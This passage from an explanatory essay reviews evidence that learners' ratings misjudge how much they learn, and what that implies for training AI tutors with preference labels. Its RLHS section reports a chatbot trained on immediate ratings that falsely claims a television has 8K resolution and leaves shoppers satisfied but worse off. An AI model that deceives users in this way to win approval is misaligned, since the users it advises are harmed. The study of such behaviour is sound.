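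The two methods used identical slides, handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while the students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class explaining, so the main difference was whether students tried the problems before seeing the solutions.

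At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. The researcher who wrote the questions had not seen the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the questions. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

Suppose we pick one student at random from the lecture and one from the active class. If ratings and test scores each follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, the lecture student would report learning more about 65% of the time, but the active-class student would do better on the test about 63% of the time. Preference labels based on the ratings would put the lecture about 0.6 Bradley–Terry points ahead, while labels based on the test would put it about 0.5 points behind.

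The students took the test within minutes, so they missed the benefit because it was hard to notice, not because it came later. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasted until the final exam. Some students might have preferred the lecture even if they had known their scores, because nearly all the students the researchers interviewed found it more enjoyable. But the main survey question was whether they had learned a great deal, and they rated the lecture higher on that even though they had learned less from it.

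### Ease mistaken for learning

Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students to find out why. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and none complained about working in groups. Ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, although the instructor had given a full solution to every problem.

Psychologists use the term "fluency" for how easily people take something in. Students rarely notice that they don't understand something during a fluent lecture, but they often do when they attempt a hard problem. Students who take the effort of working on the problem as a sign of failure will conclude that they are learning less.

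The survey data fit this explanation. Students who thought the instructor was effective, which they mostly took to mean clear, organised and smooth, rated their feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the researchers controlled for students' views of the instructor, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. This is weak evidence on its own, because students who feel they have learned a lot will probably call the instructor effective. Deslauriers and colleagues also cite an experiment that varied fluency directly. People who watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly expected to remember less than people who watched a fluent lecturer, but they remembered just as much.

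Learners can still make this mistake after taking a test. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, asked 120 students to learn the styles of 12 little-known painters from six pictures by each. The students saw all six pictures in a row for half of the painters, and saw the other painters' pictures mixed together. They then took a transfer test, in which they had to say who had painted a series of new pictures.

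In the first round of the test, students named the right painter 61% of the time after mixed practice and 35% of the time after blocked practice. A second experiment, in which each student practised in only one way, gave almost the same result. The computer told students after each answer whether they were right. When the first group finished, the researchers asked them which kind of practice had helped them learn more. Mixed practice had worked better for 78% of them, but 78% said blocked practice was at least as good, so at least 56% did better with mixed practice and failed to recognise it.

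These students were answering a factual question about what had helped them, not stating a preference for blocked practice, and they had already seen evidence of how well they had done. Kornell and Bjork suspected that the students could not connect their results to the method, so they asked 28 of them whether each painter's work had appeared in a block or mixed with others. Students were right about 74% of the mixed painters but only 55% of the blocked ones, which is close to guessing. They seem to have judged each method by how the practice had felt.

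Learners also face the credit-assignment problem. A student who does badly in an exam may not remember which topics an assistant explained outright and which it made them work through. If so, when asked later whether they endorse the assistant's approach, they will repeat their first impression instead of correcting it.

People who design practice without doing it themselves can make the same mistake. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocked practice to work better because it makes the similarities between one painter's pictures easier to see. They ran the second experiment partly because the result surprised them, and they later wondered whether they had fallen for the illusion they were studying. An annotator reading a tutoring conversation may also assume that the smoother explanation taught more, even though they don't feel the learner's frustration.

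Mixed practice is an example of what Bjork has called a desirable difficulty, which makes practice harder but improves what people remember or can do later. Other examples include spreading study over several days and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. Whether a difficulty is desirable depends on those later results, so nobody can judge it from the effort alone.

### Ratings of professors

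Students usually rate a whole course, which gives them longer to notice whether they are learning. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students and 421 teachers at the US Air Force Academy to compare such ratings with students' results in the same course and in later ones.

The Academy suits this comparison unusually well because it assigns students to professors at random. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. In introductory calculus, each professor marks one question for every student, so a generous professor cannot raise the grades of their own class. Students must also take later courses in mathematics and engineering, even if calculus put them off.

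Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised or lowered students' grades in calculus and in the later courses. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's results by about 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus was about 0.6% of the total marks.

The professors who most improved students' calculus grades differed from those who most improved their later grades. Professors' ranking by how effective students rated them had a correlation of 0.36 with their ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with their ranking by later results. The professor ranked last by later results was sixth in the student ratings.

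The ratings therefore seemed reasonable at the end of the course but wrong a year or two later. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Higher scores on all six rating questions listed in the paper were associated with worse later results, but for three of them the association was statistically significant only by a loose standard. When Carrell and West looked at all subjects in an earlier version of the paper, they described ratings as poor predictors of later results, which suggests that ratings were uninformative rather than inversely related to those results.

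The study also casts doubt on simply replacing ratings with test results, because calculus grades ranked professors differently from grades in later courses. Professors saw the calculus exam in advance. Less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it covered, while experienced ones taught more of the underlying ideas, though Carrell and West say they can only speculate about this. Students with disappointing calculus grades may instead have worked harder afterwards. In either case, a developer who trained a tutor on test results would have to choose the test carefully, because one taken too early could reward coaching.

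### Ratings and learning across many courses

For decades, the standard evidence for student ratings came from courses with many sections, in which different teachers prepare students for the same final exam. If students learn more from the teachers they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores. A widely cited 1981 review by Peter Cohen put the correlation at 0.43, which would mean that ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in exam results between sections.

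Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, showed that this figure depended heavily on small studies. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five sections, but only 0.28 in a study of 50. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly report very high correlations. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern in Cohen's data, and correcting for it reduced his estimate to 0.27.

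They then collected 97 studies of their own, most of which had few sections. The average correlation was 0.23 before they corrected for small studies and 0.12 afterwards. Differences between students probably explain some of the remaining correlation, because a section full of able students may enjoy the course and do well in the exam whoever teaches it. Among the 34 studies that took account of students' ability or earlier knowledge, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.07.

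A correlation near zero means that choosing the higher-rated teacher would be about as good as choosing at random, whereas at Harvard choosing the higher-rated method would usually have been a mistake. Results also varied between studies, with correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09 in the three largest.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Deslauriers and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only how much work students did before seeing a solution. Teachers differ in many other ways. Clear explanations may both please students and help them learn, while a teacher's accent may affect ratings without affecting learning. Students could therefore rate professors lower for making them struggle without this effect showing up in the average.

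### When the feeling of learning was higher

Later studies have not always reproduced the Harvard students' dislike of active teaching. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students also tried both methods and answered similar questions about how much they had learned. They rated the active sessions higher on all four questions, on both days of teaching.

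The researchers suggest that these students may have been better judges of their own learning because they already had a degree and had finished a year of medical school. Similarly, Deslauriers and colleagues found that the more physics their students knew beforehand, the more closely their feeling of learning matched their test scores. But prior academic performance made no difference to the medical students' preference, and the researchers who studied them say that the subject matter could also explain the contrast with Harvard.

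*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* surveyed university courses and found that, as at Harvard, students in more active classes tended to feel they had learned less. About 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The paper links the lower ratings to how instructors ran the activities, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect poor organisation rather than the effort active learning requires.

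Learning can also rise while ratings hardly move. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data. In the other, they heard about the experiment and analysed someone else's data. The active version was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but not with better evaluations or higher satisfaction. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, so a moderate effect on satisfaction could have gone undetected.

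### Explaining the method first

If students misread effort as failure, telling them so might help. Deslauriers and colleagues tried this in a physics course that used active learning all semester. Near the start, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning, including the results of the researchers' own experiment, and explained that students can misjudge how much they are learning.

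At the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped them see it more favourably. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers do not describe a comparison group that missed the talk, and students might have grown to like active learning anyway after a semester of practice. The survey asked about attitudes, so it cannot show whether students became better at judging how much they had learned.

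An assistant could add a similar explanation to a hint, such as "trying this step yourself will help you remember it". This might raise the hint's rating in a single-turn comparison even if the hint was bad, because believing that struggle is useful doesn't help a rater judge whether this particular struggle is. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend giving students an early exam so that they can see their real progress. This is harder to do in a chat, but it gives the learner evidence of progress, which an explanation alone does not.

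### Feedback that lowers performance

Teachers also criticise students' work, which is closer to honest disagreement than to withholding an answer. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 607 effects from about 23,700 observations, Kluger and DeNisi found that telling people how they were doing raised their performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. That is enough to put a typical person who received feedback ahead of about 66% of those who did not. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of cases.

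Chance alone would produce some negative results, but much of the harm was probably real. The studies averaged about 39 observations per effect. If every study had been that size and feedback always had the same true effect of 0.41, only about one result in ten would have been negative.

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about their failures had a different effect, on average, from telling them about their successes. This bears on whether disagreement has a benefit of its own, which the experiments on flattery left open. Feedback is not useful just because it is negative, so a developer cannot correct for the undervaluation of later benefits by rewarding criticism.

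The effect of feedback depended more on where it directed people's attention. In Kluger and DeNisi's account, feedback helps most when it keeps attention on the task and how to do it, and becomes less effective as it draws attention to the person. "Your plan needs one visitor in five to buy, and most shops manage two or three in a hundred" is about the task, while "You aren't cut out for business" and "You're a natural entrepreneur" are both about the person. The account gives a reason to distrust both insults and praise, even though raters would much prefer the praise.

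The meta-analysis examined how feedback affected performance, not which feedback people preferred. But if a third of feedback makes people do worse, some of the people who disliked theirs had good reason, so we can't assume that a low rating for criticism is wrong.

### Difficulties that only get in the way

Making practice harder can also reduce learning, as Kornell and Bjork showed with a task they designed for the purpose. Twenty students saw sets of phrases with the same word missing, such as "____ cracker", "____ truck" and "____ ant", and had to work out the word (fire) and remember it. They later remembered 34% of the words when all the clues to a word came together, but 22% when the clues were mixed with those for other words, because mixing made the puzzles almost impossible to solve.

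In their 2006 article *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made a much broader case against leaving learners to find things out for themselves. They argued that working memory can hold only a small amount of information at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning the method. They therefore recommended that beginners study fully worked examples, and said that guidance loses its advantage only when learners know enough to guide themselves.

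Defenders of inquiry and problem-based teaching replied that these methods normally include extensive scaffolding, so evidence against unguided discovery does not count against them. Much of the dispute is about how much help a method can include and still be called "minimal". Both sides would object to a tutor that answered every question with another question and never checked whether the pupil was making progress.

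Research on productive failure tests whether students learn more if they attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. They usually fail, but the attempt is meant to show them what they don't know and prepare them for the explanation. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies in 2021 and found that attempting problems first had an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations over teaching first. The advantage was larger when teachers followed the principles of productive failure closely. For children in the second to fifth grades, the results favoured teaching first.

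Students in all of these studies eventually got an explanation, and at Harvard they got a full solution after each attempt. This evidence supports an assistant that asks the pupil which operation would remove the 7 from 3x + 7 = 22, lets them try, and then shows the working. It offers little support for one that keeps withholding the working from a pupil who is stuck. The two assistants can look identical in a single-turn comparison, because the rater sees only the first hint.

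The rater also has to guess what the learner knows. The same hint may be a desirable difficulty for a pupil who solved a similar equation yesterday and useless to one who has never seen algebra. A parent who only wants to check a page of homework can fairly give the hint a low rating, because it wastes their time.

### Reversed, uninformative or right

Ratings most clearly favoured the less effective method when two methods covered the same content but one demanded more effort, as in the studies of physics classes and painters. A hint and a full answer to the same problem differ in the same way, so single-turn comparisons are most likely to favour the response that teaches less when raters choose between these two. Experiments with AI tutors can directly test how often this happens, which depends on the learners and the quality of the hint.

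Across whole courses and many teachers, ratings were closer to uninformative. The evidence that teachers who prepare students well for later courses get lower ratings comes mainly from calculus at a single institution. The medical students' ratings were consistent with most research on active teaching. Learners are also often right to reject an impossible puzzle or a personal insult.

Learners' ratings are sometimes the reverse of how much they learn, sometimes uninformative and sometimes right, so a developer can't correct for them simply by training a tutor to do whatever learners like least. That could work if ratings were always reversed. With mixed ratings, the tutor would make capable students think, but it would just as readily withhold help from stuck beginners.

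## AI tutors that hold back the answer

Researchers can compare hints with full answers more directly with an AI tutor than in a classroom, because they can give two groups of learners the same model with different instructions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. PNAS published their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025.

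### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

In each of the four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, so the exam was much like a transfer test.

The classes differed only in the help students had during practice. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot, GPT-4 with instructions to help solve the problem and follow the student's wishes. The rest had a guarded tutor, also built on GPT-4. Teachers had given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. It had to ask for the student's work before helping, begin with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution.

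The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the average scores with textbooks and the estimated effect of each tool, which together give these results:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made almost no difference to exam scores, where the effect was probably between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 2.

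Students did not notice the harm. In a survey after each exam, those who had used the plain chatbot rated their own learning and performance no lower than the textbook group rated theirs. Those who had used the guarded tutor believed they had done better in the exam, although they had not. They also found the practice session more useful than the other groups did. When the researchers asked how much exam time students would give up for AI help, the guarded tutor's users offered 3.7 minutes more than the textbook group, and the plain chatbot's users offered 2.2 minutes more.

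Students therefore overrated both tools relative to a textbook, but they put the two tools in the right order. This counts against the view that learners mark down a tutor for withholding answers. However, the guarded tutor was also more accurate, so students may have valued its reliable help and merely put up with the hints. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" Also, no student saw the two tools side by side.

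Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot did harm because students copied from it, not because its mistakes misled them. Its simple arithmetic errors, which students could have caught, lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did. The researchers found no sign that the faulty reasoning also lowered scores on the matching exam problems. Students with the guarded tutor wrote more messages, and by the last session their most common first message was an attempt at the answer.

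Practice scores counted towards final grades, so a student who copied an answer gained some marks. If that student had preferred a full solution to a request to show some work, the preference would have been partly a sensible response to the grading, but it would probably have undervalued the request as preparation for the exam.

### Direct help that taught more

In a newer experiment, an ordinary chatbot that had not been told to hold back answers still improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the groups could use AI, and about 70% of the students in those groups did. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without any help. Those who had not had access to AI averaged 56.3%,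 and those who had scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

Students with AI also enjoyed the work more and estimated fairly accurately how much it had helped their scores, so here their approval matched the outcome. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things and wrote the essay themselves. About 9% had it do the work for them. These students' essays got higher marks at first, but they had no advantage when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so differences between them may explain some of this contrast.

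Full solutions can also teach. In an experiment with 274 participants, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested mathematics help written by ChatGPT, which included worked solutions, against help written by human tutors and no help. Participants who saw ChatGPT's help had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. This fits the advice to give beginners worked examples and is a good reason not to treat every full solution as a failure to teach.

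Results from other trials are closer to those from Turkey. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but then reduced their persistence and their performance without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a course on mathematical proof, students who got AI help earlier than their classmates had higher homework marks but did not do significantly better in the next exam.

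Direct help seems to do the most harm when it lets learners finish a task without doing the thinking that the later test requires. The Turkish students could copy an answer and move on, whereas the undergraduates had a fixed amount of time and could use the time they saved to read. This explanation fits the trials, but none tested it by varying only how easily students could skip the thinking.

### Gains that satisfaction did not register

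The largest recent trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), followed 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The researchers randomly chose which classes would immediately introduce AI tools designed by their instructor and which would wait a term. On exams taken without AI, students with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those without them, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. That would put a typical student with the tools ahead of about 63% of students without them.

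Satisfaction in the usual course evaluations did not detectably change. The estimate was a fall of 0.11 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.10. A university choosing between the two versions by their ratings would have had no reason to pick the one that taught more. The ratings did not clearly favour the version that taught less either, so they seem to lack information about learning rather than rank the versions in the wrong order.

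Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. But the tools also included practice exams, role-play with simulated managers and help with finding course materials, and the average class used AI for three teaching purposes. The trial was too small to show how much of the gain came from withholding answers. Getting a chatbot to withhold answers was also hard. One instructor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

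A more demanding lesson can even be the more popular one. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported on a physics trial by Greg Kestin in which students who used a specially designed AI tutor scored an average of 4.4 on a test afterwards, against 3.6 for students after an active class. The students who used the tutor also felt more engaged and motivated. The trial didn't include a tutor that simply gave answers, so we can't tell whether students would have liked that even more.

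### Why ordinary chat records cannot settle it

Randomised trials of tutors are expensive, but universities already hold records of students using AI. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to 203 students on an introductory AI course. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The researchers used another AI model to classify the replies by how much of the task they left to the student.

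| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach | 40.3% |
| Gave a hint | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help | 2.2% |

The researchers then predicted each student's scores in three exams from earlier marks and the kinds of messages the student had sent. Adding the average level of help the student had received explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in scores, and the improvement was not statistically significant for any of the exams. More direct help was associated with slightly higher scores in two exams and slightly lower scores in the third.

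The analysis is too weak to rule out an effect of scaffolding. Students rarely received hints, so the analysis mostly compared explanations with solutions, and the classifier often confused those two. The sample was also small. One extra percentage point of explained variation corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12 between the level of help and the exam score. A study would need about 540 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and these exams had between 147 and 173.

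Even many more students would not make it possible to tell what caused the scores, because students got different replies largely by asking for different things. A student who has fallen behind may ask for finished code, receive it and then fail the exam because they were already behind, which makes direct help look harmful. Another may ask for finished code to save time on something they already know and then pass the exam, so direct help looks harmless. Similarly, in the proof course, students who used the chatbot more had lower exam scores, but students who doubted their own ability used it more to begin with.

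Adjusting for what students wrote can also hide a real effect. Conceptual questions made up 41% of students' next messages after an explanation but only 26% after a complete solution, when students more often asked the model to write something else. If explanations help by leading students to ask better questions, holding the number of such questions constant removes part of the benefit. Lee and colleagues therefore make no claim about cause.

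The count of replies is more informative than the exam analysis. An assistant with no teaching instructions almost never gave hints. We would expect this if training on preference labels had penalised hints, but we would also expect it from an assistant that did what students asked.

### Students and teachers want different help

The label a tutoring reply gets depends on who labels it. For *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 students and 50 educators about AI help with programming. They found that 68% of the students preferred direct help, while 62% of the educators preferred indirect help such as hints.

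Suppose each group voted this way in comparisons between a full answer and a hint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the full answer would score 0.75 points above the hint on the students' labels and 0.49 points below it on the educators' labels. On an equal mixture of the two sets of labels, it would score 0.12 points above the hint. A reward model trained on that mixture would therefore score the two responses almost equally, even though most students preferred the answer and most educators preferred the hint.

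The survey measured preferences rather than learning, so it does not establish that the educators were right. Students had reasons for wanting direct help, such as being stuck and needing a clear next step. More than half had been programming for six months or less, and beginners often need more explanation. Many of the educators were also fairly new to teaching, as 60% had taught for three years or less.

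### Teachers who could recognise good teaching

Teachers can prefer the better tutoring reply in a single-turn comparison, at least if their own judgment is the standard. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor and asked 96 high school teachers to compare it with the same model before that training. The researchers took 80 real tutoring conversations and rewrote the student's last message to ask for a particular kind of help. The student might ask for the problem to be broken into smaller goals, a comparison of two approaches, the reason for a step, or a warning about likely errors. Each model wrote a short reply, and the teachers answered "Which response teaches the student better?"

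The trained tutor won 728 judgments, lost 187 and tied 45. Leaving out the ties, it won 79.6% of the time, a lead of about 1.4 Bradley–Terry points. It won at least three quarters of the untied judgments for each kind of request.

In one example, a student was trying to find two unknown numbers in the formula for a tangent curve and asked to see a couple of approaches to compare. The untrained model went straight through to the final values. The trained tutor described two approaches and suggested starting with the first. When teachers preferred the trained tutor, they mostly said that its reply suited the approach the student had asked for. Some said that it dealt better with the student's mistake. A minority preferred the untrained model because the trained tutor's explanations could be overwhelming.

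These teachers could check each reply against the student's request, which was on the screen, and did not have to predict an exam result. Expertise can raise w, the weight a rater gives to later value, when the text contains a sign of the later benefit that the rater knows how to recognise. It probably also helped that the question was about teaching and not about which reply was more pleasant or complete.

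The tutor's advantage came from more than withholding answers. Xu and colleagues had trained it on small language models that simulated students, and rewarded it when these students got better at solving a problem. The simulation blocked any reply that gave away the final answer. Some simulated students accepted only one style of teaching, which the tutor had to work out from their replies.

| Tutor | Simulated students' accuracy after tutoring |
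|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.6% |
| Trained only with students who had no preferred style | 52.0% |
| Trained with students who wanted different styles | 69.0% |

Both trained versions of the tutor were taught not to reveal the final answer, but most of the improvement appeared only when the tutor also had to adapt. The size of that improvement is partly due to the design, because the researchers built simulated students that could not benefit from the wrong style. The final test also used the same problem as the lesson, and the simulated student could still see the conversation, so the test did not measure whether learning carried over to new problems. No human learner took part, so the teachers' votes are evidence of what teachers recognise as good teaching, not of how much anyone learned.

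Experts' preferences can miss something that matters for learning. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans and practice problems written by AI models. In a separate experiment, 2,383 people completed part of the GRE, a graduate school entry test, before and after an hour of tutoring or unrelated videos. AI tutors as a group raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, which was equivalent to the gain from human tutors. Some models that had done badly in the experts' comparisons still matched the human tutors.

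Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the explanation. In the mathematics sessions, students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those students improved more. The typical wait ranged from 2 to 31 seconds across models, a difference that an expert can't see when reading a finished lesson plan. These links are only correlations, and the test came straight after the lesson, so it could not show whether the slower tutors taught something that lasted longer.

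### How reward models treat a revealed answer

A developer who wants a tutor to follow expert judgment can train a reward model on criteria for good teaching. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) began by scoring replies to pupils' mistakes on eight qualities. Locating the mistake, providing guidance and being coherent were worth up to 1 point each. Identifying that there was a mistake and making the next step clear were worth up to 0.5 each. Not revealing the answer and sounding human were worth 0.25 each, and an encouraging tone was worth 0.05.

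A reply that revealed the correct answer lost half of its 0.25 points, or 0.125 out of a possible 4.55. One that revealed a wrong answer lost all 0.25. A reply that gave no guidance lost eight times as many points as one that revealed the correct answer. The researchers kept the penalty for revealing a correct answer low because they thought a tutor should avoid giving the answer early in a conversation but may need to give it when the pupil is clearly stuck.

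Four annotators then compared pairs of replies and agreed to put factual accuracy first, then identifying the mistake, then step-by-step guidance. Not revealing the final answer came fifth of six priorities. They also agreed that a tutor should give the solution if the conversation shows that hints have not worked. The annotators had degrees in computer science or language technology and were not chosen as teachers, so their priorities may differ from those of a classroom teacher.

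One case where people disagreed with the original scores shows why fixed point values are a poor substitute for judgment. A tutor asked for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the pupil answered 99. One reply reminded the pupil to multiply before adding, and the scoring system gave it the full 4.55. Another said only "Great try! What was your first step?" and scored 3.30, but people preferred it. Adding first would have given 66, not 99, so the reminder may have corrected a mistake the pupil had not made, while the question might have uncovered the real one.

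The best reward model that Petukhova and Kochmar trained agreed with people's choices in 74% of 414 test pairs. A much larger general-purpose reward model agreed in 64%, and another, given a written description of good tutoring, agreed in 68%. Training a tutor with the general-purpose model would therefore reward the reply people thought worse in more than a third of such pairs.

Stricter penalties are not necessarily better. When Xu and colleagues also penalised their tutor directly for giving away an answer or using the wrong style, its average score on a separate test of teaching quality fell from 79.2% to 70.6%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to 66.0%. Another reward model judged that test, so the scores do not measure learning, but they suggest that penalising forbidden replies can make a tutor worse at guiding students.

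Raters can apply the exception for stuck pupils in a single-turn comparison, because they can read the conversation so far. If a pupil has already failed to use two hints on 3x + 7 = 22, the rater can see that a third hint is probably a bad idea and choose the worked solution. On the first turn the rater has no such evidence, so a rater who favours the hint has to trust that the tutor will explain if the pupil gets stuck.

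## Asking again later, or showing the rater a simulated outcome

A rater who prefers a tutor's hint to a full answer has to guess whether the hint will help, because the pupil has not tried it yet. Developers could avoid the guess by asking the user for a label days or months later, or by simulating what happens next and showing the rater the result straight away.

### Simulating what happens next

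Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed the simulated version. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works in four steps:

1. A user asks a chatbot for advice.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A world model, meaning an AI model that predicts how events unfold, simulates the result.
4. The rater sees the conversation and the result, and then gives the label.

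The rest of the training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. For each subject they collected 11,000 comparisons, using a larger AI model as both the customer and the world model. In the shopping comparisons, the simulated customer consulted two shops' chatbots and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. These labels cover short conversations instead of single replies, but without a simulated outcome they have the same weakness, because the customer gives them before finding out what the purchase is like.

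### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the total benefit the user gets after the conversation ends:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Each r is the benefit in one period, such as a month. N is how many periods ahead the evaluation covers, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later periods less weight. The user's utility depends on s, the true state of the world, and on z, the user's state of mind after the conversation, which guides the user's actions. EU(s, z) is the average utility of a user with state of mind z when the world is in state s.

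foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs P

The conversation affects the foresight value through both the user's decision and the user's beliefs about the world. A chatbot can therefore raise it either by improving the decision or by making the user too optimistic. The conversation affects the hindsight value only through the user's decision, so the chatbot gets no reward for false optimism.

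This works only if the world model's prompt leaves out the chatbot's claims. If the prompt included a false claim that a television has 8K resolution, the model might simulate the delivery of an 8K television, and the rater would then reward the false claim. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. For the lunch-box user, the prompt would include her savings, prices and decision to launch, but not the chatbot's encouraging reply.

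Leaving out the conversation stops the chatbot's statements from distorting the simulation, but it doesn't correct the world model's own mistakes. If the world model also predicted that one visitor in five would buy a lunch box, it would simulate a thriving shop, and the rater would still favour the encouraging reply.

The simulation must also look far enough ahead. If the shop closes in its eighth month, a three-month simulation shows a shop that is still open. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much stopping early can distort the difference in utility between two ways of behaving:

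largest error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

R is the gap between the best and worst possible benefit in one period. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the error can be as large as 9 points at N = 0, which the researchers equate with ordinary RLHF. The maximum error falls to 3.1 points at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50. These figures cover only the error from stopping the simulation early, not errors in the simulation itself.

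### Choosing a television

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the full details, but the customer has to ask.

| Option | Price | 8K resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | Yes |

A chatbot trained on immediate labels told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. A chatbot trained on hindsight labels recommended C.

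Liang and colleagues give a customer a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an option that lacks the required feature. For any other purchase, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If only A and C are suitable, buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

A customer who believes the false claim expects to score 1 by buying B. A customer who gets the correct advice expects about the same from C, but pays $428 more. The false claim therefore looks at least as good as the truth when judged by foresight. If only one in ten televisions with an unspecified resolution has 8K, the hindsight value of buying B is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The hindsight value of buying C is about 0.97, slightly less than 1 because B might have been suitable and cheaper. A rater who sees the simulated result will usually learn that B lacks 8K and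 prefer the chatbot that recommended C.

### Simulated shoppers and real ones

With simulated shoppers, reinforcement learning on immediate labels turned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, into a chatbot that shoppers liked but that harmed them. Their average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight labels instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Even a crude simulation helped, since utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself acted as the world model.

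The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

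| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots. If ratings follow bell curves, a random user of the RLHS chatbot would have given a higher rating than a random user of the other about 49% of the time before the outcome and 71% of the time after it. Hindsight training also made the immediate ratings more informative about utility. The two were related among users of the RLHS chatbot, but not detectably among users of the other.

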